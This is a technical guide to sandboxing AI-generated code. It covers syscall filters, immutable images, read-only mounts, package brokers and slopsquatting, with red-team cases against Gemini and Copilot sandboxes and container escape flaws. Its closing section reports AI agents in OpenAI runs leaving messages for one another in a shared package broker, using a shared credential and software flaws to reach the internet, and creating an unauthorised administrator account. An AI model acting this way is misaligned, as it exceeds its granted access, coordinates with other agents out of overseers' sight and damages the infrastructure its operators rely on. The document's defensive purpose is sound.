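System call filters do little about service failures. A program that misuses the package broker makes the same kinds of call as one that uses it properly. Both open a connection, send data and read the reply. A filter could block all internet connections, because the type of connection is a plain number in the call, but then the program could not install packages.

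| Failure | Filter on the AI-written program | Filter on the runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Inner failure | Still works in a container, but not in a microVM whose guest kernel has fallen | Still works, but has nothing to limit yet |
| Runtime failure | The code has already got past it | Limits what the code can do on the host |
| Host failure | Useless | Useless |
| Service failure | Can block all internet connections, but cannot choose between destinations | Does not affect permitted traffic |

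The right-hand column is of little use to the example service, because code in its containers already makes system calls directly to the host kernel. An operator who moves to gVisor or microVMs gains a new boundary and a process behind it that is worth restricting.

### What five products restrict by default

In a May 2026 preprint, Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked how many of these restrictions real products apply. They looked at seven: seccomp, AppArmor, SELinux, user namespaces, reduced capabilities, no_new_privs and a limit on the number of processes. For each product, they inspected the runtime's process on the host to see which restrictions were active. If one was missing, they read the product's source code to see whether an operator could add it without modifying the product.

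They ran everything on one physical server, with fixed software versions and each product's default settings. The server used AppArmor, which they treat as incompatible with SELinux on the same host, so they skipped SELinux for all five products.

| Product (engine) | Active by default | Operator can add | Blocked by the product | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
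| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Daytona (runc) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 16 | 6 | 5 |

The restriction was active by default in only 8 of the 35 combinations. In another 16 it was available, but the operator would have to add it. None of the five runtimes had an AppArmor profile, even though Ubuntu, the server's operating system, loads AppArmor automatically. None used a user namespace either, so every runtime process ran as root on the host.

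Five of the six blocked combinations belong to Daytona, the container product. Daytona always starts its containers in privileged mode, a Docker setting for containers that need extensive control over the machine. This turns off Docker's seccomp profile and AppArmor, rules out a user namespace and prevents the operator from setting no_new_privs. The limit on processes is blocked because Daytona has no setting for it. The underlying container runtime, runc, supports all seven restrictions. Daytona therefore lacks protections that an operator might expect from a product built on a standard container engine.

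Daytona's one active restriction was that the process that sets up the container had no capabilities. This offers limited reassurance, because privileged mode would give capabilities back to the program that runs afterwards.

gVisor's one blocked restriction is easier to miss. If an operator asks Docker to apply an AppArmor profile to a gVisor sandbox, gVisor discards the request without an error. The operator's configuration file would list a restriction that does not exist.

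The study also shows that an inspection can miss a filter that is in place. Linux applies seccomp filters to individual threads. In Arrakis, the main thread had no filter, but the other 32 threads, which handle the guest's requests, all had one. Andronchik and Lokhmakov at first checked only the main thread and recorded the filter as missing.

The 16 combinations that an operator could add are the least certain results, because the researchers inferred them from source code without testing them. They expect some to fail in practice, particularly user namespaces for microVMs, because a monitor may lose the access it needs to the processor's virtualisation features. They also did not test whether any restriction stops an attack. The results show how these versions of the products behaved on one server, and later releases may behave differently.

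### How much filters help against real exploits

The Linux kernel offers many opportunities for attack. Over the two years to May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted a total of 11 published flaws in the five sandbox engines and about 3,500 in the kernel. Many of the kernel flaws will be in drivers and features that no sandbox can reach, but enough remain to justify blocking unneeded system calls.

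Two of those kernel flaws involved vsock, a type of connection between a virtual machine and its host. According to the study's analysis, a program in an ordinary container could reach the flawed code in the host's kernel directly. A program in a microVM could reach it only in the guest kernel, and gVisor does not pass requests for this type of connection to the host. This protection works without anyone knowing about the flaws in advance, which is the main advantage of blocking unneeded calls over waiting for updates.

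*From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes a project called SecQuant, which analysed the code of known exploits and checked which of the system calls they need can be reached from a container. Runtimes designed for security scored between 4.2 and 7.5 times better than the default ones. These scores measure exposure, so they don't show how much rarer break-ins become.

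In a newer study, Rossi and colleagues tested system-call filters on nine widely used server programs, including the web server Nginx and the database PostgreSQL. They compared a single filter for a program's whole life with a narrower filter for the period when it is serving requests. They assessed both against 45 recent kernel flaws that attackers exploit through particular system calls. The narrower filter gave better protection against 17 of the flaws (38%) and made no difference for the other 28. The researchers chose flaws that a system-call filter could plausibly block, so the share would probably be lower among kernel flaws in general.

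Filters fail when an exploit uses only calls that the program also needs. The same survey describes a study of 106 exploit programs and the filters that the tool Confine automatically generates for containers. Looking for suspicious sequences of calls could have stopped between 60% and 86% of the exploits that got past Confine's filters. The individual calls in these sequences were often unremarkable. An ordinary seccomp filter judges each call separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones, so it cannot detect such sequences.

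A system call filter that blocks only some exploits protects much less against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a host's kernel has ten unrepaired flaws, and the filter has an 80% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others. A program that can exploit only one of the flaws, picked at random, fails 80% of the time. But the chance that the filter blocks all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so a program that can try every flaw will usually find one that works. With only two unrepaired flaws, the chance of blocking both rises to 64%. A filter therefore makes prompt updates more valuable.

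Andronchik and Lokhmakov also warn against judging a product by how few calls its filter allows. Firecracker's filter was the tightest they measured, yet both of the Firecracker flaws published in those two years could help code escape. gVisor's filter allows more calls, but no escape flaws in gVisor were published in that period. By their own descriptions, one Firecracker flaw was in the monitor and the other was in the jailer, which seems a simpler explanation than their suggestion that the flaws lay in kernel code the filter still allowed. A filter on the monitor restricts the system calls the monitor can make to the host, but it cannot correct mistakes in the monitor's own code. Its benefit comes after someone has exploited a flaw, so counting escape flaws is a poor test of it.

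### Why most filters are loose

Rossi and colleagues report that most production software sets a permissive system call filter when it starts and rarely changes it. Filters stay loose because developers often do not know which system calls their programs make, restructuring a program to use several filters takes work, and new features usually take priority.

A filter that is too strict breaks programs, sometimes in ways that are hard to diagnose. The usual way to build a filter is to run the program, record its system calls and allow only those. Rossi and colleagues did this with the server programs' own test suites, which covered an average of 79% of the code. The filter would block any call that appears only in the remaining 21%. If the code that handles a full disk needed such a call, for example, the program would fail when the disk filled up.

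The same filter can also behave differently on different machines, so a program can pass every test on a developer's machine and break in production. For example, according to the Linux kernel documentation, some machines can answer certain requests without a system call, while others need one.

System call filters also become outdated as the kernel and libraries change. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend an allow-list, which refuses every call it doesn't name. A deny-list blocks only the calls it names, so it permits any dangerous new kernel call until somebody adds it to the list. An allow-list can break a working program when an updated library starts using a call that isn't listed. This is the better way to fail for untrusted code, because users will report a broken program, whereas nobody is likely to report a dangerous call that succeeds.

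Killing the process is the safest response to a forbidden system call, but it also ends legitimate programs that could have continued without the call. Returning an error code lets the program try something else. In a system that runs AI-generated code, the error may also go back to the model, which can rewrite the code to avoid the call. The model may instead try to get around the restriction, so the operator should log refused calls as well as returning errors.

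gVisor illustrates the price of a small interface. It does not support io_uring, a fast method of reading and writing data, so programs that depend on it fail. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted this missing feature in gVisor's favour, since io_uring has a history of serious flaws. A customer whose database needs it would disagree.

System calls are hard to restrict for AI-generated code because nobody knows beforehand what the program will do. Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?* (2026) recommends a profile tailored to each application instead of Docker's general-purpose default, which blocks around 44 calls. That suits a web server that keeps doing the same thing, but the example service runs a new program for each request, and one customer's forecasting library may need calls that another customer's never makes. The practical compromise is to base the filter on Python and the libraries the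 service supports, and accept that it will allow more calls than any one program needs.

According to *From Hypervisor to Container*, an automated tool called SysCap removed 62% of unnecessary system calls across 193 Docker images and listed the capabilities each image needs, 5.3 on average. The operator of the example service could run such a tool on the service's standard image, but would have to allow for libraries that customers install later.

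Changing the filter as a program moves between phases is harder. SysComb, software by Rossi and colleagues, does this automatically for server programs by detecting when they reach a chosen point in their code. While the servers handled requests, filters that could only become stricter allowed 21% fewer system calls on average than a single filter would. SysComb does not work directly with interpreted languages such as Python, because the points it detects are in compiled programs. It could monitor the Python interpreter, but someone would first have to work out how the interpreter's internal functions relate to what the AI-written program is doing.

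The example service could separate installation from execution without such a tool. It would first install the forecasting library under a filter that allows a connection to the broker. It would then close that connection and add a stricter filter that blocks new internet connections before starting the AI-written program. Since a process cannot remove a filter, the program could not contact the broker even if it became root in the container. The customer could not install another library halfway through the analysis unless the orchestrator started a fresh sandbox for it.

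## Immutable images and read-only mounts

Immutable images and read-only mounts are simpler ways to protect a sandbox's files than AppArmor and similar tools, which need detailed rules. A system-call filter, unlike AppArmor and similar tools, cannot protect one file while leaving another open to changes.

An image is a packaged file system from which a host starts sandboxes. In the example service, it contains Python and the standard libraries. The contents of an immutable image do not change after engineers build it, and its name is a cryptographic digest, a short code calculated from those contents. To change a file, an engineer builds a new image with a new digest and uses it to replace the old one.

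A mount attaches a directory or disk at a particular place in a file system. A read-only mount forbids programs from writing there while the sandbox runs.

An image can be immutable while the container's filesystem is writable, and a read-only mount can hold files that change. By default, Docker starts a container from a fixed image and puts an empty writable layer on top. A program with root access could overwrite one of Python's own libraries, and that container would use the altered library until it ended. The next container would get the original, because the change was only in the writable layer. Now suppose the operator of the example service keeps a list of public holidays in a directory on the host, mounts it read-only in every sandbox, and edits it each December. No sandbox can change the list, but the operator's edit would change the dates in any sandbox running at the time.

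Immutable images and read-only mounts work best together. The sample Kubernetes configuration in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* specifies its image by digest, makes the whole root file system read-only, and limits temporary storage to 512 mebibytes. Each session gets its own sandbox, so any files the code can change disappear when the session ends.

### How a machine checks an image

People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as "python:latest". Whoever controls the registry, the server that stores images, can point a tag at a different image at any time. Digest pinning avoids this:

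1. The build software calculates a hash, a fixed-length code, for each part of the image. Changing even one byte of the part would give a different hash.
2. It lists these hashes in a small file called the manifest, then hashes the manifest. That last hash is the image's digest.
3. The operator writes the digest into the service's configuration.
4. A host that downloads the image recalculates the hashes and rejects the image if any of them differs.

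The digest shows that the host received the image the operator chose, but not who made the image or whether it is safe to run. To show who made it, the build system signs the digest with a private key, and the host or cluster checks the signature with the matching public key before starting a sandbox. A malicious image uploaded by an attacker who controls only the registry will fail this check, but an attacker who controls the build system can get one through, because that system holds the private key.

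Hosts usually make these checks once, before the image first runs, and then rely on the copy on their own disk, which somebody could alter later. The Linux feature dm-verity keeps checking after the image starts running. It divides a read-only disk into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then groups the hashes into blocks and hashes those, repeating this until one root hash remains. A one-gibibyte image has 262,144 blocks. With 32-byte hashes, 128 hashes fit in a block, so the hashes fill 2,048 blocks at the first level, 16 at the second and 1 at the third. They take up about 8 mebibytes in total, less than 1% of the image.

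When a program reads a block from the disk, the kernel hashes the block and follows the chain up to the root hash, which takes at most four calculations in this example. If any hash doesn't match, the read fails. To change a file undetected, an attacker would also have to change every hash above it, including the root hash, so the root hash has to come from somewhere the attacker cannot write to.

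Verified boot can supply a trusted root hash, which the kernel uses to check the data on a read-only partition. When the machine starts, its firmware checks the signature on the boot loader, the boot loader checks the kernel, and the kernel starts with a root hash that the same signatures cover. Immutable host systems protect the whole operating system this way. Bottlerocket, Amazon's operating system for running containers, has a read-only system partition protected by dm-verity. To update it, the machine writes a complete new version to a spare partition and restarts from there. If the new version fails to start, the machine can return to the old one.

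| Measure | What it checks | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest pinning | The download matches the chosen image | At download | Later changes on the host's disk |
| Signing | A holder of the key approved the image | Before the sandbox starts | Flaws in an approved image |
| dm-verity | Each block matches the original | At each read from disk | Code in memory, writable disks |
| Verified boot | The boot loader and kernel are approved versions | Each time the machine starts | Attacks after it has started |

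### What they protect

All of these measures protect integrity by keeping programs and settings as the operator built them. They also deny an attacker a lasting foothold. If the operator of the example service saved time by using the same sandbox for 50 customers in turn, and the first customer's program replaced a Python library, the altered copy could read the spreadsheets of the other 49. Using a new sandbox for each customer would prevent this. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* makes the same argument against keeping a sandbox across users. Starting a new sandbox takes time, but a pool of running, unused sandboxes can hide most of the delay.

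A sandbox becomes more dangerous as it ages, even with a single user. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's red team warns that long-running sandboxes collect cached credentials, generated scripts and code from earlier projects. The team suggests either creating a sandbox for each task or destroying and recreating it on a schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines. A weekly schedule is much weaker than a new sandbox for each task, because a foothold planted at a random moment would last three and a half days on average, long enough to copy a customer's files.

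A program can still read files in an immutable image or on a read-only mount, so neither keeps those files secret. OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for blocking reads. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the project folder writable and one settings folder read-only, but prevents the agent from opening files ending in ".env" because developers often keep passwords in them.

Immutable images and read-only mounts also don't stop malicious code from running in memory. The Python interpreter can run an AI-written program without storing it permanently on disk. Most programs also need writable scratch space, and the forecasting program has to save its result. Linux can forbid starting compiled programs from a scratch directory, but Python can still open a script there and run it, because the kernel treats this as reading a file. The image's digest also doesn't cover any library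 the customer adds after the session starts.

### After each kind of failure

Code that becomes root in its container may try to make a read-only directory writable again. The kernel blocks this if the operator has removed the container's capability to change mounts. A container in privileged mode keeps that capability, so root can usually make the directory writable. In a microVM, code that controls the guest kernel can ignore every mount rule the guest enforces. The operator can instead have the virtual machine monitor present the disk as read-only, so that the monitor rejects writes whatever the guest kernel does.

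A read-only mount no longer protects the image after a runtime failure, because the code then has the monitor's rights on the host. Many microVMs may start from one shared image file. If the monitor can write to that file, a single failure could let the code alter the image for every later customer on the host. The operator should make the file read-only for the monitor's user account, a restriction that the host kernel enforces.

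Code that controls the host's kernel can bypass every read-only rule on that host. It can remount any directory as writable and skip the dm-verity check, which is also kernel code. But it cannot make an altered system pass verified boot without the signing key or a flaw in the boot process. A host restarted or rebuilt from a verified image therefore starts with clean system software.

Restarting from a clean image leaves the same kernel flaw in place unless somebody has updated the image, so the attacker may get in again the same way. Logs, settings and customers' files are on a separate writable partition that the boot checks do not cover, and passwords stolen before the restart still work. The checks must also begin outside the compromised kernel, in the firmware or on another machine, because a compromised host can falsely report itself as clean.

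Neither measure limits a service failure. A program can email a confidential file even if every directory in its sandbox is read-only. Digest pinning does help if the permitted service is the image registry. Code that obtains a credential for uploading images could replace the image behind a tag, and new sandboxes started from that tag would run the attacker's version. Hosts that use a pinned digest would still start the original.

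| Failure | Read-only mount | Immutable image |
|---|---|---|
| Inner failure | Works if something outside the code's control enforces it | The next sandbox starts clean |
| Runtime failure | Limits the code only where the host kernel enforces it | Clean, unless the runtime can write to the stored copy |
| Host failure | Useless | A rebuilt host starts with clean system software |
| Service failure | Does not affect permitted traffic | A pinned digest defeats a swapped tag |

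### Files written inside and run outside

Coding agents are a harder case than the forecasting service because they exist to change files that somebody will use later. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's own computer runs in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, which typically limits it to the current project folder. The developer works in the same folder with unsandboxed programs.

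Some files in a project folder can make developer tools run commands. Git, the version-control system most developers use, can run programs called hooks at set moments, such as just before it records a change. Code editors read settings files that may tell them to start a command. If the sandboxed code writes a hook that runs before a change is recorded, it does nothing until the developer records a change from a normal terminal. Git then runs it with the developer's full rights. The sandbox worked as designed, so this is closest to a service failure, with the shared folder as the permitted route.

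The remedy is to mount the locations of these configuration files read-only, even though the rest of the folder is writable. NVIDIA's team makes this one of its three mandatory controls. The user can edit the files by hand but cannot approve a change by the AI, because the team warns that people who face repeated approval requests may start to accept them without reviewing them. A malicious hook configuration can also spread through a project's shared repository to everyone who copies the project.

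OpenAI's sample profile keeps a folder of editor-related settings read-only for this reason. A page of Codex documentation on Mintlify describes an experimental Linux mode in which the root file system is read-only and the agent can write only to selected folders. Codex then remounts Git's folder and Codex's settings folder as read-only within those writable folders.

The list of protected files is easy to get wrong. NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw in the sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The sandbox protected one settings file but left another unprotected if it did not exist when the sandbox started, because its folder was writable. Code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and add commands that would later run with the host's privileges. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

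This mistake is easy to make with mounts because a mount needs an existing file or folder to attach to. An operator can create an empty file in advance and mount it read-only, or make the whole settings folder read-only. Protecting the folder is safer because it also covers files that a future version of the editor will look for.

Even a perfect list of read-only files has to omit the program the agent was asked to write, which the developer will then run. Build scripts and tests have the same problem. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* gives a useful rule, never to mount anything writable into a path that is later executed, but a coding agent can't follow it completely. NVIDIA therefore also recommends running the whole editor, and every program it starts, in the sandbox, so that a malicious hook runs there too.

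Moving the editor into the sandbox makes work less convenient, and so do read-only mounts. Git stores its records in the same folder as its hooks, so an agent that cannot write to that folder cannot commit its work. The operator can make only the hooks and settings read-only, or let a trusted program outside the sandbox commit the changes with hooks turned off. For most teams, read-only mounts are worth adding first because they take little effort. Moving the editor into the sandbox is worth the trouble when the agent reads material from strangers.

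The example service avoids most of this because its orchestrator takes a single result file out of the sandbox and runs nothing from it. However, the customer's spreadsheet program is trusted and runs outside the sandbox. If the result could contain macros (small programs stored in a spreadsheet), the customer might run the attacker's code by opening a forecast. The output folder has to be writable, so the orchestrator should refuse results that contain macros.

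### Images that leak

Untrusted code can read the sandbox image, but operators tend to think of the image as a set of tools and forget this. If an engineer leaves a password or internal source code in the image, a failure of the inner sandbox layer may expose it, often without the code needing root access. Researchers who checked two commercial Python sandboxes for this kind of exposure got very different results.

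*We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes how Carta and a colleague tested Gemini at a 2024 event where Google invited researchers to attack its AI products. Gemini could run Python in a gVisor-based sandbox. The researchers did not escape the sandbox, although Google offered $100,000 for an escape, and all their attempts to connect to the outside failed. However, they could read the sandbox's contents, which included internal Google source code.

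The title overstates what the researchers obtained. Google's security team had approved the source code for public exposure before the launch. The real leak was a set of internal data-format definitions, including some for credentials and for the categories Google uses to classify user data. The definitions contained no user data, but Google treats them as highly confidential. An automated build step had included them in case the program needed them, which it did not.

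*How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) reports that a team at Eye Security, a Dutch security company, could read the scripts that start and manage the sandbox Microsoft had added to Copilot in April 2025, and that they became root in its container. Although the inner layer had failed almost completely, the team gained "absolutely nothing" from it. Root's own directory was empty and the logs held nothing of interest. Outgoing traffic was off, and Microsoft had patched every known way out of the container. Microsoft rated the flaw as moderate and fixed it by July.

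The amount each sandbox leaked depended largely on what its image contained. Researchers obtained confidential material from Google's sandbox without escaping it, but got almost nothing from Microsoft's even after taking control of the container. These are two cases that the researchers chose to publish, so they can't show how common such leaks are. A read-only root file system would not have prevented the Google leak, since the researchers only needed read access. It would probably have helped Microsoft, because the flaw involved a system directory that the ordinary user could write to.

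Cutting off network access does not prevent secrets from leaking either, because a sandbox has to return its output to someone and that output can contain them. NVIDIA's team found that it could often obtain credentials from chat-based agents through the conversation after network controls had blocked more direct routes.

It is safest to assume that every customer will eventually read the whole image, so engineers should leave out credentials, internal code and tools that only the build needs. They should inspect the finished image as well as the list of its intended contents, because a review of that list alone would have missed what Google's build step added.

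A secret is hard to remove once it is in an image. Images consist of layers, and a file that an engineer adds in one layer and deletes in the next remains in the first. The running program cannot see the file, but anyone who can download the image can recover it. Because images are immutable, nobody can edit the old one, and copies of it may remain on many machines. The engineer has to build a new image and revoke the exposed secret.

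### Read-only rules with gaps

A directory mounted read-only in Linux may still contain writable parts, because the read-only setting traditionally applies to one mount and not to other mounts inside it. For example, a data directory may contain a folder where a separate disk for temporary results is attached. If the operator mounts the directory read-only in each sandbox and the sandbox receives the disk along with it, programs may still be able to write to the disk. Linux 5.12, released in 2021, added a way to apply the setting to a whole tree of mounts at once, but the container software has to use it. An operator can find such gaps by trying to write to every mounted directory from inside the sandbox, as root.

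The software that sets up the mounts can also have flaws. The Linux kernel presents some of its settings as files, and a container that could write to them could take over the host. The container runtime runc hides these files or makes them read-only. In November 2025, the advisory *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three flaws in this protection, each of which could lead to a full escape. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, released with the advisory, correct them.

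All three flaws require a container to start with a specially chosen set of mounts, so an operator who runs only trusted images is not exposed. The example service is fairly safe because it builds its own image and adds the AI-written program after the container has started. A service that lets customers supply images is exposed, and so is one in which an agent builds images, because build instructions can also specify mounts.

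Sarai's analysis of which other layers would have helped is a good illustration of how hard it is to count layers:

- Docker's usual AppArmor profile blocks one flaw, in the hiding of files, but not another, in the setup of the container's console.
- SELinux does the reverse. It should block the console flaw, but does not help with hidden files.
- The remaining flaw lets an attacker avoid the labels that both tools rely on, so a combined attack could get past either of them.

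Neither AppArmor nor SELinux made hosts safe, but more basic measures did help. A user namespace that leaves out the host's root user protects against the file-hiding and console flaws, because the kernel's ordinary file permissions then block the write. Running the program as an ordinary user does the same, provided it cannot regain root rights. For the remaining flaw, Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself has few privileges.

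Replacing runc with another runtime might not have helped, because crun and youki had similar flaws. Sarai attributes this to how easy the mistakes are to make. A fourth runtime, LXC, also had similar bugs, but its developers do not count them as security flaws because they consider any container without a user namespace insecure. Similarly, Knight and Leveson found that their students made the same mistakes when they separately wrote the same kind of program.

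### Images that grow stale

The main objection to an immutable image is that its flaws remain until someone replaces it. An operator who pins a digest and never updates it will start the same vulnerable image thousands of times a day, and every integrity check will pass because the image hasn't changed.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured a form of this problem by checking how long each of the five products they studied had stayed on the same version of its sandbox engine, such as Firecracker. Their figures do not cover the Python packages inside an image, but in both cases the cause is that someone wrote down a version number and did not revisit it.

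| Product | How it chooses its engine version | Time on that version, May 2026 | Published flaws left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Follows the latest release | 0 days | None reported |
| Daytona | Takes the version supplied with Docker | Current | None reported |
| microsandbox | Updates every one to three months | Current | None published for its engine |
| E2B, run by the operator | Fixed default | 399 days | One, for at least 44 days |
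| Arrakis | Fixed in the source code | At least 471 days | Two, for at least 90 and 7 days |

The age of a version overstates the danger. Arrakis stayed on one version of its engine for 471 days, through 12 newer releases, but for most of that time the study lists no published flaw that an update would have fixed. The relevant exposure runs from the day a fix comes out to the day the operator installs it. The longest such gap in the table is about three months, which is still a long time because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw.

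The two products that were slowest to update use microVMs, which isolate code more strongly than containers, while the container product was up to date. The delay came from the products rather than the engines they are built on, since engine developers who announce flaws and fixes together almost always released the fix the same day.

Operators have reasons to delay updates, since a new version can break things, as the runc fixes did. According to *USN-7851-2* (2025), Ubuntu's first update caused faults in some runc packages, and Ubuntu published a second on 24 November to correct them. Sarai also describes an early version of the patches that sometimes prevented containers from starting on busy machines, perhaps 3% of the time in the worst case. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that Ubuntu considered it too intrusive to adapt the fixes to the older version in its standard runc package. An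 operator who relied on that package would have waited indefinitely for the fixes.

The best reply to the objection is to rebuild the image on a schedule. An automated job takes the newest versions, builds an image, tests and signs it, and puts the new digest in the configuration. Suppose the job runs once a week and testing takes a day. A fix released at a random time then reaches customers after four and a half days on average and eight at most. If the new image breaks something, the operator can go back to the previous digest, which still identifies exactly the same files. In this respect, frequent updates are less risky with fixed images than with edits to running machines.

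Updating on a schedule also works better than waiting for security announcements, because gVisor's developers often release a fix long before anyone publishes the flaw. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the fixes for four recent flaws had been available for 165 to 458 days before the flaws were published. An operator who updated only after an announcement would have run a flawed version for months while the latest release already contained the fix.

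Rebuilding an image helps only if the software versions in it change. A weekly job that builds from the same list of pinned versions produces the same old software with a new date, so a person or a program has to update the list too. Old images remain a risk because their signatures are still valid, and an attacker or a careless engineer could start one. The operator can prevent this by refusing to run any image more than, say, 30 days old.

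Automatic updates would add a malicious library release to the image as readily as a fix. Waiting a few days before accepting ordinary releases gives other people time to notice a malicious one, and the operator can make an exception for urgent security fixes.

In the example service, the Python image, runc, and the hosts' operating system each need their own update schedule. Rebuilding the Python image every week would not have fixed the November 2025 flaws, which were in runc.

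## Package brokers: supplying software without opening a way out

An image contains only the libraries someone chose in advance. In the example service, if a customer's forecast needs a library that the Python image lacks, the sandbox gets it from the package broker.

Packages are bundles of code that other people wrote and published, and most Python programs depend on several. Without a forecasting package, the model would have to write the statistical code itself, which is slower and easier to get wrong. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) found that ChatGPT's sandbox could install Python and JavaScript packages and use them on a customer's files, although it could not contact the internet. OpenAI had set up the installers to fetch packages through an internal broker. The broker's login, for an account named "reader", was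 in the sandbox's environment, where any program running there could find it.

Installing a package through a broker takes four steps:

1. The installer in the sandbox asks the broker for a package by name, and often for a particular version.
2. The broker checks who is asking and whether its rules allow the package. The rules may refuse known malware, very new releases, or anything that is not on a list.
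3. The broker looks for a stored copy. If it has none, it either refuses the request or fetches the package from a public registry and keeps a copy.
4. The broker sends the file. The installer can compare the file's checksum, a hash like the ones that identify images, with the value it expects before unpacking it.

The installer repeats this for every package the first one depends on, so one line in a program can lead to dozens of requests. Some packages also run their own code during installation, so a harmful one can act before the AI-written program starts.

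### Mirrors, proxies and approved sets

Brokers differ mainly in when they contact the public registry. A full mirror copies the whole registry on a schedule. A caching proxy starts empty and fetches each package the first time a sandbox requests it. An approved set contains only packages the operator has chosen.

| | Full mirror | Caching proxy | Approved set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts the registry | On a schedule | When a sandbox asks for something new | When the operator adds or updates a package |
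| Package the operator has never heard of | Available | Available | Refused |
| Main drawback | Needs a lot of storage | Gives sandboxes a route to the internet | Customers wait for missing packages |

The caching proxy is the most convenient of the three, because it needs little storage and nobody has to predict which packages customers will want. But it is also an egress route, because code in the sandbox controls what the proxy requests over its own internet connection. In the example service, the egress filter does not stop this, because only permitted traffic between the sandbox and the broker passes through it.

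If the proxy works properly, the code can choose only the name of a package in a registry the operator has approved. That name leaves the network, so it can still leak a little information. A flaw in how the proxy picks its destination is far more serious, because the code might then use the proxy to contact any website. With a full mirror, nothing a sandbox does triggers an outside request, but code that took over the mirror could still use the mirror's connection.

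A route to the internet is one of four hazards that a broker can bring. The others are:

- harmful packages, which the broker delivers exactly as it was built to do;
- storage that separate runs can all write to, which lets them pass messages or files to one another;
- credentials worth stealing, including the sandbox's login to the broker and the broker's own administrator accounts.

Scanning packages for malware reduces only the hazard of harmful packages. Even with a very good scanner, a broker may still be dangerous in the other three ways.

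### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes write install commands for packages that do not exist. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install the package, which security researchers call slopsquatting. The attack takes little effort because anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI, the main Python registry, or npm, its JavaScript counterpart, and neither reviews first uploads.

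The standard study of nonexistent package names in generated code is *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), in which Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages in commercial models' output did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In total, the models produced 205,474 different nonexistent names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The one open-weight model did no worse than the commercial models, but the best of the five only matched the best model from 2024. These figures are about a fifth lower than those in earlier versions of the paper, which used old package lists and counted some correct code as errors.

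All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these differ by one character from a registered package. An attacker who registered one of the shared names could reach users of several companies' models. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that attackers can collect such names by monitoring models' output at scale. Churilov estimates that a sweep the size of his would cost about $1,160.

Of the 2,282 package names that at least one model invented, people registered only 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some people register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

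These rates matter more to a service that installs packages automatically than to a programmer who reads the code first. When the models answered Python questions, between 3.9% and 5.9% of their answers contained an invented name. If the rate were 5% for the example service, which runs 10,000 programs a day, about 500 programs a day would request a nonexistent package. If strangers had registered 1% of those names, about five programs a day would install a stranger's package. The true number is probably lower, because forecasting programs mostly use a few popular libraries and an agent that can search the registry may make fewer mistakes. Still, an invented name normally produces an error that the model can correct, and once somebody registers the name, the package installs without an error.

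Checking that a package exists is therefore a weak defence. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for models that run on a user's own computer and tested it on 300 prompts. Half of the names it flagged were on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so an existence check would have accepted them. An approved set avoids this problem because it excludes any name the operator has not chosen, even if it is registered.

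### How long to wait before accepting a release

An approved set does not protect against an attacker who takes over an already approved package. In September 2025, an attacker tricked the maintainer of chalk, debug and other popular npm packages into giving up his login, then published malicious versions. Later that month, a worm called Shai-Hulud used stolen publishing credentials to insert itself into hundreds of npm packages.

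The registry removed the malicious versions of chalk and debug within hours, so a broker that accepted only releases at least a day old would never have delivered them. This is the main argument for a waiting period. Waiting seven days allows more time for malicious releases to be discovered and causes little inconvenience for ordinary updates.

Waiting helps only if someone else finds the attack in the meantime. In 2024, a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used in most Linux systems, went unnoticed for about five weeks, so a seven-day wait would have let it in. Waiting is also a poor defence against invented package names. An attacker can register one early, and a malicious package that nobody else uses can sit in the registry for months without anyone examining it.

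Security companies scan new releases as they appear, and their scans work just as well if every operator waits a week before using a release. This addresses some people's worry that nobody would be left to discover attacks if everyone waited. A short wait is worthwhile for an approved set, where many people use each package and a bad release is likely to attract attention, but it should not be the only check.

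### The July 2026 incident

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved all four hazards. The company was testing models with ExploitGym, which evaluates whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's research sandboxes got packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own machines. According to OpenAI, many of the sandboxes used the same credential.

The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a protein database file it needed. It left a note in the broker asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own. The shared credential let them write to the broker, so they did not need a software flaw to do this. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them use the broker to fetch material from the internet.

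On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and another flaw to gain administrator access. Their activity overloaded the broker, and it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day, found an unauthorised administrator account and took the broker offline.

Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the broker, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the paths with the known flaw and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. The repairs seemed to work at first, as the rebuilt broker rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

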